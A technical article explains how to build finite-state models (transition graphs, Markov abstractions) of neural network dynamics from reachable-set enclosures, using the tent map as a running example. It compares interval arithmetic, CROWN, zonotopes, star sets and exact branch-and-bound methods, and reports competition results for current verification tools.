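# Finite-state models of neural networks built from reachable sets, and their approximation error

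## What a finite-state model of a neural network is

A finite-state model of a neural network is a discrete approximation of a network that acts on continuous quantities, such as positions or speeds. Some networks compute the next state of a system from its current state, and feeding each output back in as the next input produces a sequence of states with no fixed end. The finite-state model divides the continuous range of states into a finite number of regions and records, for each region, where the network can send the state next, or how likely each move is. Control engineers and computer scientists call such a model a finite abstraction or a symbolic model. They use it mainly for verification, which means proving that a system will avoid danger or reach a goal.

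### How a network becomes a rule of motion

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and passes every entry through a fixed function, the activation. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, write one such step as

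zₖ₊₁ = hₖ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ the biases, and hₖ is the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs is a continuous function made of straight pieces, with kinks where some neuron switches on or off.

Such a network can become a rule of motion in two ways. In one, engineers record how a system moves and train the network to predict the next state from the present one:

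x(k+1) = Φ(x(k), u(k)).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is an outside input such as a steering command, and Φ is the trained network. Yang and colleagues assume that Φ is a good model only inside a "working zone" that the training samples cover. This restriction is sensible, and it means the finite model only has to describe that zone.

In the other case, the network is a controller. It chooses an action, and the environment then moves to its next state according to a known law. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) separates open-loop control, where the action depends only on the time step, from closed-loop control, where the network computes the action from the current state. A finite-state model needs the current state to determine the next one, and closed-loop control ensures this because the current state determines the action.

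For some environments the network and its surroundings fuse into one larger network with no error at all. *BernBRS* (2026) does this for a controller π acting on an affine environment, that is, one that only multiplies by matrices and adds constants:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·clip(π(x(t)), −1, 1) + c.

The construction adds neurons to each hidden layer to copy the state forward, so the state is still available after the controller computes its output. An extra layer then clips this output to between −1 and 1, the limits of the action. The environment's step and the part of the next layer before its activation are both affine, so they combine into one affine map. *BernBRS* uses activations built from Bernstein polynomials, but ReLUs can also clip and copy, since relu(z + 1) − relu(z − 1) − 1 equals clip(z, −1, 1) and relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x.

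Either way, once something fixes the outside input, one function takes the present state to the next. This function is the network map.

### The tent map, a network with two neurons

The smallest interesting example has one input, one output and two hidden neurons:

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2), for x in [0,1].

Up to x = 1/2, only the neuron relu(x) is active, and T(x) = 2x. Beyond 1/2, both neurons are active, and T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which is why mathematicians call T the tent map. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds it from the same two neurons and applies one more ReLU to the result, so that the output is 0 outside [0,1]. The text also notes that an input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0 and 1, so the output is always a valid next input.

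Applying this simple network repeatedly produces complicated behaviour. Starting from 0.3, the states are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and then they alternate between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. Starting from 0.31, they are 0.62, 0.76, 0.48, 0.96 and 0.08. The initial gap of 0.01 doubles at each step and reaches 0.32 after five. Applying T k times gives a function with 2ᵏ straight pieces, so ten steps give 1,024. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) uses these pieces to prove that deep networks can compute functions that shallow networks of reasonable size cannot. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) illustrates, with a curved relative of the tent map called the logistic map, that slightly changing the weights of a network that represents such a map can completely change the long-run behaviour.

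### Cells, enclosures and the transition graph

A partition divides the region of interest into finitely many non-overlapping cells, and each cell becomes one state of the finite model. For the tent map, cutting [0,1] at 1/3 and 2/3 gives three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right.

The reachable set of a cell is the exact set of outputs the network gives for inputs in that cell. For example, as x goes from 1/3 to 2/3 in cell 2, T(x) rises from 2/3 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 2/3, so the reachable set is [2/3, 1].

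The exact reachable set of a network with many neurons can take a great deal of computation to find, so programs usually compute an enclosure, also called an over-approximation. An enclosure is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger, by an amount that depends on the bounding method. For example, [1/6, 1] would be a correct but loose enclosure for cell 2. The excess, written e, is the greatest distance from a point of the enclosure to the reachable set. Here it is the distance from 1/6 to 2/3, which is 1/2.

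The transition graph has one node for each cell, and an edge from cell i to cell j when the enclosure for cell i intersects cell j. Its adjacency matrix represents the same graph with zeros and ones. The loose enclosure [1/6, 1] overlaps cell 1, so it would add an edge from cell 2 to cell 1. This edge would be called spurious because the network maps no state in cell 2 to cell 1.

With exact reachable sets, the graph on thirds takes a minute to work out by hand:

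| Cell | Inputs | Exact outputs | Overlaps in an interval | Only touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1/3] | [0, 2/3] | cells 1 and 2 | cell 3 |
| 2 | [1/3, 2/3] | [2/3, 1] | cell 3 | cell 2 |
| 3 | [2/3, 1] | [0, 2/3] | cells 1 and 2 | cell 3 |

Counting only overlaps of positive length, the graph has five edges: 1→1, 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 and 3→2.

The last column of the table concerns a real trajectory. At x = 2/3 the tent map gives 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, so a state that starts there stays there. The point lies on the border of cells 2 and 3, and neither cell has an edge to itself in the five-edge graph, so the graph has no path for this trajectory. The five-edge graph is therefore not sound, because a sound finite model must include every behaviour of the network.

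A sound tool must also include cells that the image of a cell only touches at the border. Osipenko (1998), in *Symbolic Analysis of the Chain Recurrent Trajectories of Dynamical Systems*, includes them by definition, because the cells are closed sets, which contain their own borders, and one shared point is enough for an edge. With the partition into thirds, this adds 1→3, 2→2 and 3→3, for a total of eight edges. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use half-open cells instead, so that each border point belongs to exactly one cell. If 1/3 belongs to cell 2 and 2/3 to cell 3, the exact graph has six edges, the original five and 3→3. A program that has only a closed enclosure cannot determine whether the network attains the border point, so it has to keep the touching cell anyway. The five-edge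 graph is still the most convenient for reasoning by hand. It is wrong only for states whose trajectory at some time lands exactly on 1/3 or 2/3, and those states have total length zero.

### Adding probabilities and choices

A transition graph shows which moves are possible but not how often they happen. A Markov chain adds the frequencies. *Dynamical systems and complex networks* (Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad, 2024) defines a Markov chain as a random process on a set of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. A matrix of transition probabilities describes the chain, and each row adds up to 1. In cell 1, for example, the tent map doubles every number, so the half of the cell below 1/6 stays in cell 1 and the other half moves to cell 2. The chain therefore moves from cell 1 to each of these cells with probability 1/2. The matrix of such fractions is the Ulam matrix.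 The network itself is deterministic, and the probabilities arise because only the cell is known, not the exact state.

A Markov decision process adds a choice of action before each move. For example, a room in the cell "cold" might move to "warm" with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain that finite models of random systems with a control input typically take this form, and that without the input they reduce to Markov chains.

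Often we can compute only bounds on the probabilities, such as 0.85 to 0.95 for the heated room. A model that uses these bounds is called an interval Markov model. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) uses an interval Markov decision process as the finite model of a learned network with noise. At each state, an imagined adversary picks any distribution that the bounds allow. If the bounds are correct, a strategy that succeeds against every such adversary will also succeed with the true probabilities.

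### What the finite model is for

Each run of the network gives only one trajectory from one starting state, and the tent map shows that this may reveal little about a starting state next to it. Yang and colleagues complain that verification by computing trajectories takes a lot of computation, too much for a system that needs its answer while running. With a transition graph, a program does the heavy computation in advance by computing the edges once. Questions about the network then become questions about a finite graph.

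Yang and colleagues drew such graphs for two networks that had learned the motion of handwriting, using 28 cells for one and 27 for the other, and they argue that the drawing makes a black-box model interpretable. That is fair if "interpretable" refers to behaviour, since the graph shows which regions follow which. It doesn't show how the weights produce those transitions.

A computer can also check every path through the graph against a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of states with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". This established technique is called model checking. On the five-edge graph of the tent map, the statement "whenever the state is in cell 2, the next state is in cell 3" holds because cell 2's only outgoing edge leads to cell 3. The statement "every trajectory eventually reaches cell 3" fails because a path can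 stay in cell 1 for ever. It is also false for the tent map itself, because a trajectory that starts at 0 stays there.

Practical statements are longer but of the same kind. Peper and colleagues consider a vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers by changing its heading. They require it to come within 8 units of a goal and, until then, to stay in bounds and more than 5 units from the centre of an obstacle. Dividing each of the three coordinates (two for position and one for heading) into ten parts gives 1,000 cells. If the finite model is sound, searching it covers all starting positions, which no number of test drives can do.

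The drawback is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. At ten divisions per coordinate, a system with six coordinates needs a million cells. Samari and colleagues cite this growth as the reason for using methods that avoid cells altogether. The best known of these is the barrier certificate, a function on the state space that satisfies certain inequalities and thereby separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. A barrier certificate can prove safety without a partition, but it does not show where the states go, and failure to find one does not show whether the system is safe.

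### Where the idea comes from

The method is older than its use on neural networks. In *A Collection of Mathematical Problems* (1960), Stanisław Ulam proposed dividing the state space into finitely many pieces and replacing the evolution of probability densities with a finite matrix. Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad still count Ulam's method among the simplest and most popular of its kind. In 1980 C. S. Hsu introduced cell-to-cell mappings in *A Theory of Cell-to-Cell Mapping Dynamical Systems*. He argued that because measurements and computer arithmetic have limited accuracy, a state variable can in practice be treated only as a collection of very small intervals, not as a continuum of points. Osipenko's symbolic image is the transition graph in almost its present form. The bibliography of *Construction of attractors and filtrations* lists a 1983 paper by Osipenko on it, and the 1998 article calls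 the construction close to Hsu's. In *Encodings of trajectories and invariant measures* (2020), Osipenko showed that the paths of the symbolic image converge to the true trajectories as the cells shrink.

This work deals with general maps, often derived from differential equations. A trained network is easier in one respect, because its weights give an exact formula for the map, whereas Samari and colleagues stress that many physical systems have no accurate model. The difficulty with a network is computing where the formula sends a whole cell at once.

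Convergence as the cells shrink is of limited use when only a few thousand cells are feasible. For a model of a given size, it matters both what the model guarantees about the network and how much it overstates what the network can do. A model can be sound and still greatly overstate the network's behavior. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, consider the extreme case of a partition with a single cell. For the tent map, this cell is the whole interval [0,1], with one edge from the cell to itself. Every trajectory of the network follows a path in this graph, so the model is sound. But it also allows every sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, including those the tent map can't produce.

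## Enclosing the outputs of one cell

A cell is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate of the state. A program has to compute the enclosure from these limits and the weights of the network map Φ. The main difficulty is handling the ReLUs. The affine part of each layer is easier, because multiplying by a matrix and adding constants turns a box into a flat-sided shape that a short list of numbers describes exactly.

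Let z be a ReLU's input, called its pre-activation, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every x in the cell. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is affine on the cell, so a program can represent it without error. The ReLU's kink at zero lies inside the range only if l < 0 < u. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls such a neuron unstable.

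On the middle cell of the tent map, [1/3, 2/3], the neuron relu(x) is active throughout because its pre-activation runs from 1/3 to 2/3. The neuron relu(x − 1/2) is unstable because its pre-activation runs from −1/6 to 1/6. The exact reachable set is [2/3, 1], and the reader can compare any enclosure with it by hand.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and nothing else. Describe the input box by its centre c and its half-widths d. An affine layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

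c′ = Wc + b and d′ = |W|d,

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [relu(l), relu(u)]. After the last layer the result is again a box. Each layer needs two multiplications by a matrix, so bounding a whole cell costs about as much as running the network twice.

On the middle cell, relu(x) has the range [1/3, 2/3] and relu(x − 1/2) has the range [0, 1/6]. The output is 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2). Doubling the first range gives [2/3, 4/3], and multiplying the second by −4 gives [−2/3, 0]. Their sum is [0, 4/3], and the excess is 2/3.

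Each step is exact on its own, but the final addition introduces error because it allows any value of one neuron to occur with any value of the other. Reaching 4/3 would require relu(x) = 2/3 and relu(x − 1/2) = 0. The first holds only at x = 2/3 and the second only for x ≤ 1/2, so no input satisfies both. This is the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic tracks the ranges of two quantities but not their dependence on the same input. The simplest example is x − x, which is always 0, but for which interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1].

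The error depends on the network's weights as well as on the function they compute. The expression 1 − relu(2x − 1) − relu(1 − 2x) is also the tent map on [0, 1], but its interval enclosure on the middle cell is [1/3, 1], half as wide as before. No network with one hidden layer that computes the tent map can give a narrower enclosure on this cell. With a single input, each hidden neuron's contribution is monotone across the cell, and interval arithmetic adds the widths of these contributions. Their sum is at least the total amount by which the output rises and falls. The tent map rises by 1/3 and then falls by 1/3 on this cell, so the enclosure is at least 2/3 wide, while the reachable set is 1/3 wide.

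Additional layers loosen the enclosure further. Applying the tent map twice gives a network with two hidden layers, or three if the intermediate value has its own layer. Starting from the enclosure [0, 4/3], interval arithmetic gives [−10/3, 8/3] for the second application, while the correct interval is [0, 2/3].

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

The remedy is to keep each bound as a function of the input for as long as possible and to put in numbers only at the end. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, do this with a method called CROWN. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

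αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A stable neuron is already affine, so it needs only one line.

CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces every neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and every neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is an affine expression in the pre-activations of that layer, and hence in the neurons of the layer before. Repeating the replacement layer by layer leaves an affine expression in x alone. To maximize this expression over a box, CROWN sets each coordinate to its upper limit if the coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. For a lower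 bound, it exchanges the lines and takes the minimum instead.

On the middle cell of the tent map, the upper line for relu(x − 1/2) is (x − 1/2)/2 + 1/12. The weight of this neuron is −4, so the lower bound on the output uses the upper line:

2x − 4·[(x − 1/2)/2 + 1/12] = 2x − 2x + 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The two terms in x cancel, which could not happen in interval arithmetic, and the lower bound is exact. The upper bound on the output uses the lower line:

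2x − 4α(x − 1/2) = (2 − 4α)x + 2α.

With α = 0 this is 2x, and with α = 1 it is 2 − 2x. Both have a maximum of 4/3 on the cell, the first at the right end and the second at the left, so either choice gives the enclosure [2/3, 4/3]. With α = 1/2 the coefficient of x is zero, the upper bound is 1, and the enclosure [2/3, 1] is exact. For a general α the upper bound is 1 + |2α − 1|/3.

The procedure needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. A program can get them from interval arithmetic, or it can treat each neuron in turn as the output and run the backward pass from it. The second method gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues say the total time is on the order of m²n³. In 2018, this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

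The bounds lose precision because the lines leave a gap around the kink of each unstable neuron. A wide range [l, u] in an early layer widens this gap and makes more of the later neurons unstable. These losses are smaller on small cells. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note that the bounds tighten as the input box shrinks and are exact on a single point, and that interval arithmetic is the special case in which all the lines are horizontal.

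When a network acts as a controller, the dependency problem can return outside the network. For example, if the environment's next state is x + u and the controller computes u = −x, the next state is always 0. But if one program bounds u over the cell [−1, 1] and another adds the ranges of x and u, the result is [−2, 2]. Jafarpour and colleagues, who study such controllers, describe overly large estimates as a well-known consequence of joining a network verifier directly to a separate tool for the environment. For affine environments, the fused network from the previous section avoids this because the linear bounds run back through the environment and the controller together.

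### Choosing the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the choice affects only how tight the bound is. Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On the middle cell of the tent map, u equals |l| and the area is 1/72 for every α, but the bound on the output ranges from 1 to 4/3 depending on α. The rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of 4/3.

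An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Here that is 1/2, so Fast-Lin finds the exact image. But on large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues could certify input disturbances 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin could. The best slope depends on the weights that come after the neuron, and a rule based only on l and u doesn't account for them.

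Xu and colleagues therefore treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. This version is called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the algorithm: compute a range for every layer with interval arithmetic, choose starting slopes, carry the bounds through the network, adjust each slope slightly to tighten the output bound, reset any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint, and repeat. With no repetitions and starting slopes of 0 or 1, the algorithm is the earlier method DeepPoly.

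For the tent map, the upper bound 1 + |2α − 1|/3 falls steadily as α approaches 1/2 from either side, so gradient descent with small enough steps brings the enclosure as close to [2/3, 1] as we like. In a large network, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, so the enclosure may be looser than it could be, but it is valid after any number of steps. Each step requires one more full pass through the network.

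With good slopes, added depth also loosens the enclosure less. If the first application of the tent map has the enclosure [2/3, 1], both neurons of the second application are active throughout that range. The second application is then exactly 2 − 2t for t in [2/3, 1], so the enclosure for two steps is the correct [0, 2/3].

### Zonotopes and star sets

Linear bounds treat one output at a time, but when a state has several coordinates, the shape of the enclosure also matters. Suppose a network maps each x in [0, 1] to the pair (x, x). Its reachable set is a diagonal line segment, but exact bounds on each coordinate give the whole unit square. The square can touch many cells that the diagonal misses, and each of them would add an edge to the transition graph.

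A zonotope can represent the diagonal. It is the set of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₖgₖ, with every ε between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are the generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. An affine layer acts exactly: the centre becomes Wc + b and each generator g becomes Wg. For an unstable ReLU, a common choice is the strip between Fast-Lin's two parallel lines, which in this notation is

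λz + μ + μ·ε, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here ε is new and specific to this neuron. It represents the part of the output that the lines do not determine.

In the tent map's middle cell, x = 1/2 + ε₁/6. The always-active neuron has the same value. The unstable neuron has λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/24, so its output is ε₁/12 + 1/24 + ε₂/24. Twice the one minus four times the other is

1 + ε₁/3 − ε₁/3 − 1/6 − ε₂/6 = 5/6 − ε₂/6.

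The shared ε₁ cancels, and what remains is the interval [2/3, 1]. The zonotope is exact here for the same reason as Fast-Lin.

The enclosure loses precision because both sides of the strip have the same slope, even where another slope would suit the output better. Most of the computation is multiplying the generators by the weights, and each unstable neuron adds one generator. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes two tools built on zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT. CORA processes its zonotopes in batches on a GPU.

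Star sets replace the fixed limits on the ε with more flexible conditions. Link (2025), in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, defines a star by a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the generators, and a predicate P, which is the set of permitted coefficients. The star is the set of points Vα + c with α in P, where α is now a list of coefficients, not a slope. For the analysis, Link requires P to be a bounded convex set with flat sides. An affine layer changes c and V but not P.

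For an unstable ReLU with output r, a program can add r as a new coefficient and put three inequalities into P:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and r, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the method is called the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, and using it doesn't require choosing a slope. For the tent map's middle cell, the corners in terms of x and r are (1/3, 0), (1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/6). The output 2x − 4r takes its largest and smallest values at corners, where it equals 2/3, 1 and 2/3, so the enclosure is [2/3, 1].

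Computing a bound from a star requires solving a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Doing this for every neuron is slow, so some tools first estimate the ranges with a zonotope, as Link explains. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) also found that linear programs took much longer than its own bound propagation on networks that classify small colour images. If the ranges [l, u] of all neurons stay fixed, the best slopes in α-CROWN give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues add that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound, because it can also adjust the slopes that determine those ranges, while the linear program takes the ranges as given.

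### A network that defeats the triangle

The better methods have no error on the tent map, but they have some on the following network with two inputs. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses the network relu(x) + relu(y − x), which computes max(x, y) for x and y between 0 and 1. Its exact range is [0, 1]. The table gives the enclosures for both examples.

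| Method | Tent map on [1/3, 2/3] | Excess | max(x, y) on the unit square | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4/3] | 2/3 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 or 1 | [2/3, 4/3] | 1/3 | [0, 3/2] | 1/2 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 1/2 | [2/3, 1] | 0 | [0, 3/2] | 1/2 |
| Zonotope | [2/3, 1] | 0 | [0, 3/2] | 1/2 |
| Star set with triangles | [2/3, 1] | 0 | [0, 3/2] | 1/2 |
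| Exact method | [2/3, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | 0 |

For max(x, y), the upper bound on the output depends on the upper line of relu(y − x), which is the same for every α. At x = y = 1 the neuron outputs 0, but the line's value is 1/2.

Different weights don't help as long as the network has one hidden layer. The function max(x, y) bends upwards along the line x = y, so the network needs neurons with positive output weights whose kinks lie on that line and whose combined bend is at least as large as that of max(x, y). At the corner (1, 1), the pre-activations and true outputs of these neurons are zero, but the triangle relaxation allows each neuron to output up to half of its largest value on the square. Together, these errors can add at least 1/2 to the network's true output of 1. The limit comes from relaxing each neuron separately, so a better solver for the same triangles would not remove it.

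Cutting the square into smaller boxes reduces the error but never removes it. Hjort and Rezine repeatedly halve the range of x, keeping the half next to 1. If y still ranges over [0, 1], the upper bound after n halvings is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 4/3 after one halving and 1026/1025 after ten. The bound always exceeds 1 because the line x = y still runs through the box, which keeps the neuron unstable. For a finite model, an error of a thousandth matters only if a cell border lies between the true bound and the computed one, in which case it produces a spurious edge.

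### Exact methods

An exact method must handle each side of the kink separately. On the tent map's middle cell, the program cuts at x = 1/2. The output is 2x on the left piece and 2 − 2x on the right, and both pieces have the image [2/3, 1]. For max(x, y), the program cuts along x = y. The output is y where y ≥ x and x where y ≤ x, and neither x nor y exceeds 1.

Star sets make this a general procedure. At each unstable neuron, the program splits the star in two. It adds the inequality z ≥ 0 to one part and z ≤ 0 to the other, sets the neuron's output to zero in the second part, and drops any part that is empty. The final stars together cover the reachable set exactly, and each corresponds to one linear piece of the network. The number of pieces determines how much computation is needed. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive, although many of them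 are usually impossible.

A mixed-integer program leaves the search through the combinations to a general solver. It gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, and requires

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force r = z if δ = 1 and r = 0 if δ = 0. The solver then finds the exact maximum or minimum of an output. If δ could also take values between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe precisely the triangle from before, so the exact and relaxed answers differ only because δ must be a whole number.

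Most of the strongest tools combine quickly computed bounds with splitting, a scheme called branch and bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN as sound but incomplete, meaning that they never confirm a false statement but may fail to confirm a true one. Branch and bound starts with such a method. If the bound doesn't settle the question, the program splits the problem, bounds the parts, and repeats this on those that remain open until every part has an answer or, in practice, the time limit is reached.

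The program can split the input box or a neuron. Splitting the box is simple and works well with few inputs, but it may never finish, as the max network shows. Splitting a neuron into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 removes its instability at once, but the bounds then have to take the inequality into account. CROWN takes the maximum over a whole box, and half of the unit square cut along a diagonal is not a box. Xu and colleagues showed that if a program ignores the inequalities, branch and bound can fail to reach an answer even after splitting every neuron, because some combinations of splits contain no input and the bounds do not reveal that they are empty. Their tool uses a linear program to check for these empty combinations only when it has to. They report a speed-up of around 30 times over a basic version that uses linear programs throughout, and of up to 3 times over the best complete tools of the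 time.

*Beta-CROWN* builds the inequalities into the bounds. Each split adds a term with an adjustable multiplier β to the backward pass, and gradient descent tunes β together with the slopes α. The method therefore doesn't have to solve a linear program for each part, and it can bound thousands of parts at once on a GPU. Hjort and Rezine instead cut the input space along the line or plane where the neuron's linear bound is zero, and change the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis. On a collision-avoidance benchmark, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an established tool that cuts only parallel to the original axes. The comparison isolates the effect of the cuts, as they intended, but it doesn't show that the tool is among the fastest of 2026. They also state that their procedure is not guaranteed to terminate.

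Link, by contrast, first approximates every neuron in the network with a triangle. If the resulting enclosure reaches a forbidden region, the program checks whether any input leads there. If none does, it finds the neuron whose triangle introduced the false point, treats that neuron exactly, and computes the enclosure again.

Branch and bound gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a finite model needs a set, but the method is easy to adapt. To find the largest value of an output on a cell, a program can check whether the output stays below some number t, then narrow t down by bisection. It can also check directly whether any state in cell i lands in cell j, which is all the transition graph requires.

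### How hard the exact problem is

Xu and colleagues say exact verification is NP-hard, citing a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for all problems whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows whether such algorithms exist.

A benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe shows why. Edoardo Manino built it by turning logical formulas into networks. Each formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem, called 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron relu(b − a − c) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

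This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a cell also contains everything in between. The tent map T can enforce the restriction, because on [0, 1] it is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output is the sum of T over all inputs. For a formula with v variables, the reachable set of the cell [0, 1]ᵛ then contains a point with first output at least 1 and second output at most 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether a reachable set meets a given region could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, even if it handled only networks with a single hidden layer.

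The construction needs one input for every variable of the formula, and a finite model rarely has more than a few coordinates. With few inputs, the worst case is much milder. If there are two inputs, the kinks of 300 neurons in one hidden layer are straight lines, which cut the plane into at most 45,151 regions, few enough for a program to check them all. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with depth, since the tent map applied k times has one input and 2ᵏ pieces. For the networks considered here, the number of layers and the size of the cell therefore predict difficulty better than NP-hardness does.

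### What current tools handle

The annual verification competition is the best guide to how the tools perform in practice. Its organisers run all tools on machines of equal cost. For each question, a tool receives a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and must either prove that the condition holds for the whole box or find an input that violates it. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions (94 per cent). Vibecheck, which two people built over two months by having an AI system write the code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679.

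The entrant SuperSimple searches for violations and otherwise applies CROWN and α-CROWN once, without the splitting done in branch and bound. It proved 544 conditions, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. A finite model that relies on one pass of linear bounds per cell is therefore much less precise than current tools allow, although smaller cells make up for some of the loss.

The exact questions have become routine for networks of the size that controllers often have. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons in 6 layers. Three tools answered all 186 questions within the 116-second limit for each, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues wrote that Reluplex, the solver from Katz and colleagues, could take several hours on a network with the same numbers of inputs and neurons,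 though for a somewhat different question. But dividing each of the 5 inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 cells, and at two seconds per question, answering one question for each cell in sequence would take about 56 hours.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, states that the tool can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. Control problems are also closer to finite models than image classification is. The competition's cersyve benchmark, for example, combines a controller, the environment's motion and a safety certificate in one network, and its questions cover the entire state space, which has two to six dimensions. A small number of programs can solve such problems. Three tools solved all 12 cersyve questions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck again solved everything on a set of 80 questions about the stability of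 controlled systems, but the next best tool solved only 9.

Large image networks remain difficult. On a set of 60 questions about networks trained to be robust, the best tool solved 38, or 63 per cent, but 18 of the 60 were included because α,β-CROWN had failed to finish them in 1,000 seconds. On Manino's logical formulas, which have up to 100 variables, four tools solved all 100 questions, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

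*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for networks in a control loop. Methods that propagate sets through the system handle more dimensions but lose precision, while methods that encode everything as a combinatorial problem stay precise but take much more computation. For a finite model with thousands of cells, it makes sense to compute fast bounds everywhere and use exact methods only for the transitions that matter.

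The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. If a tool wrongly reports that some state moves from cell i to cell j, it adds a spurious edge to the finite model, but if it wrongly rules out any such transition, it removes a real edge and makes the model unsound.

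## Building the transition graph and what it proves

Once a program can enclose the outputs of one cell, it builds the transition graph by doing the same for every cell. It starts from the network map Φ and a region of interest divided into cells C₁, …, C_N, and works in four steps:

1. For each cell Cᵢ, compute an enclosure Eᵢ.
2. For each pair of cells, set e(i, j) = 1 if Eᵢ and Cⱼ have a point in common, and e(i, j) = 0 if they don't.
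3. Add one more state, "outside", for everything beyond the region, and draw an edge to it from each cell whose enclosure sticks out of the region.
4. Give the outside state an edge to itself.

Two boxes intersect exactly when their ranges overlap in every coordinate, so the second step only compares numbers. On a regular grid, the program can skip most of the comparisons because the limits of Eᵢ and the cell width determine the first and last cells that Eᵢ touches in each direction. Computing the enclosures takes nearly all the running time.

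For a network in a control loop, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* encloses the outputs of a starting set in a box, then encloses the outputs of that box, and repeats this to build a tube around all trajectories from the set. The tube covers only as many steps as the program computes. The graph uses the same N cells at every step, so N enclosures are enough for paths of any length, but it does not record where in a cell the state was.

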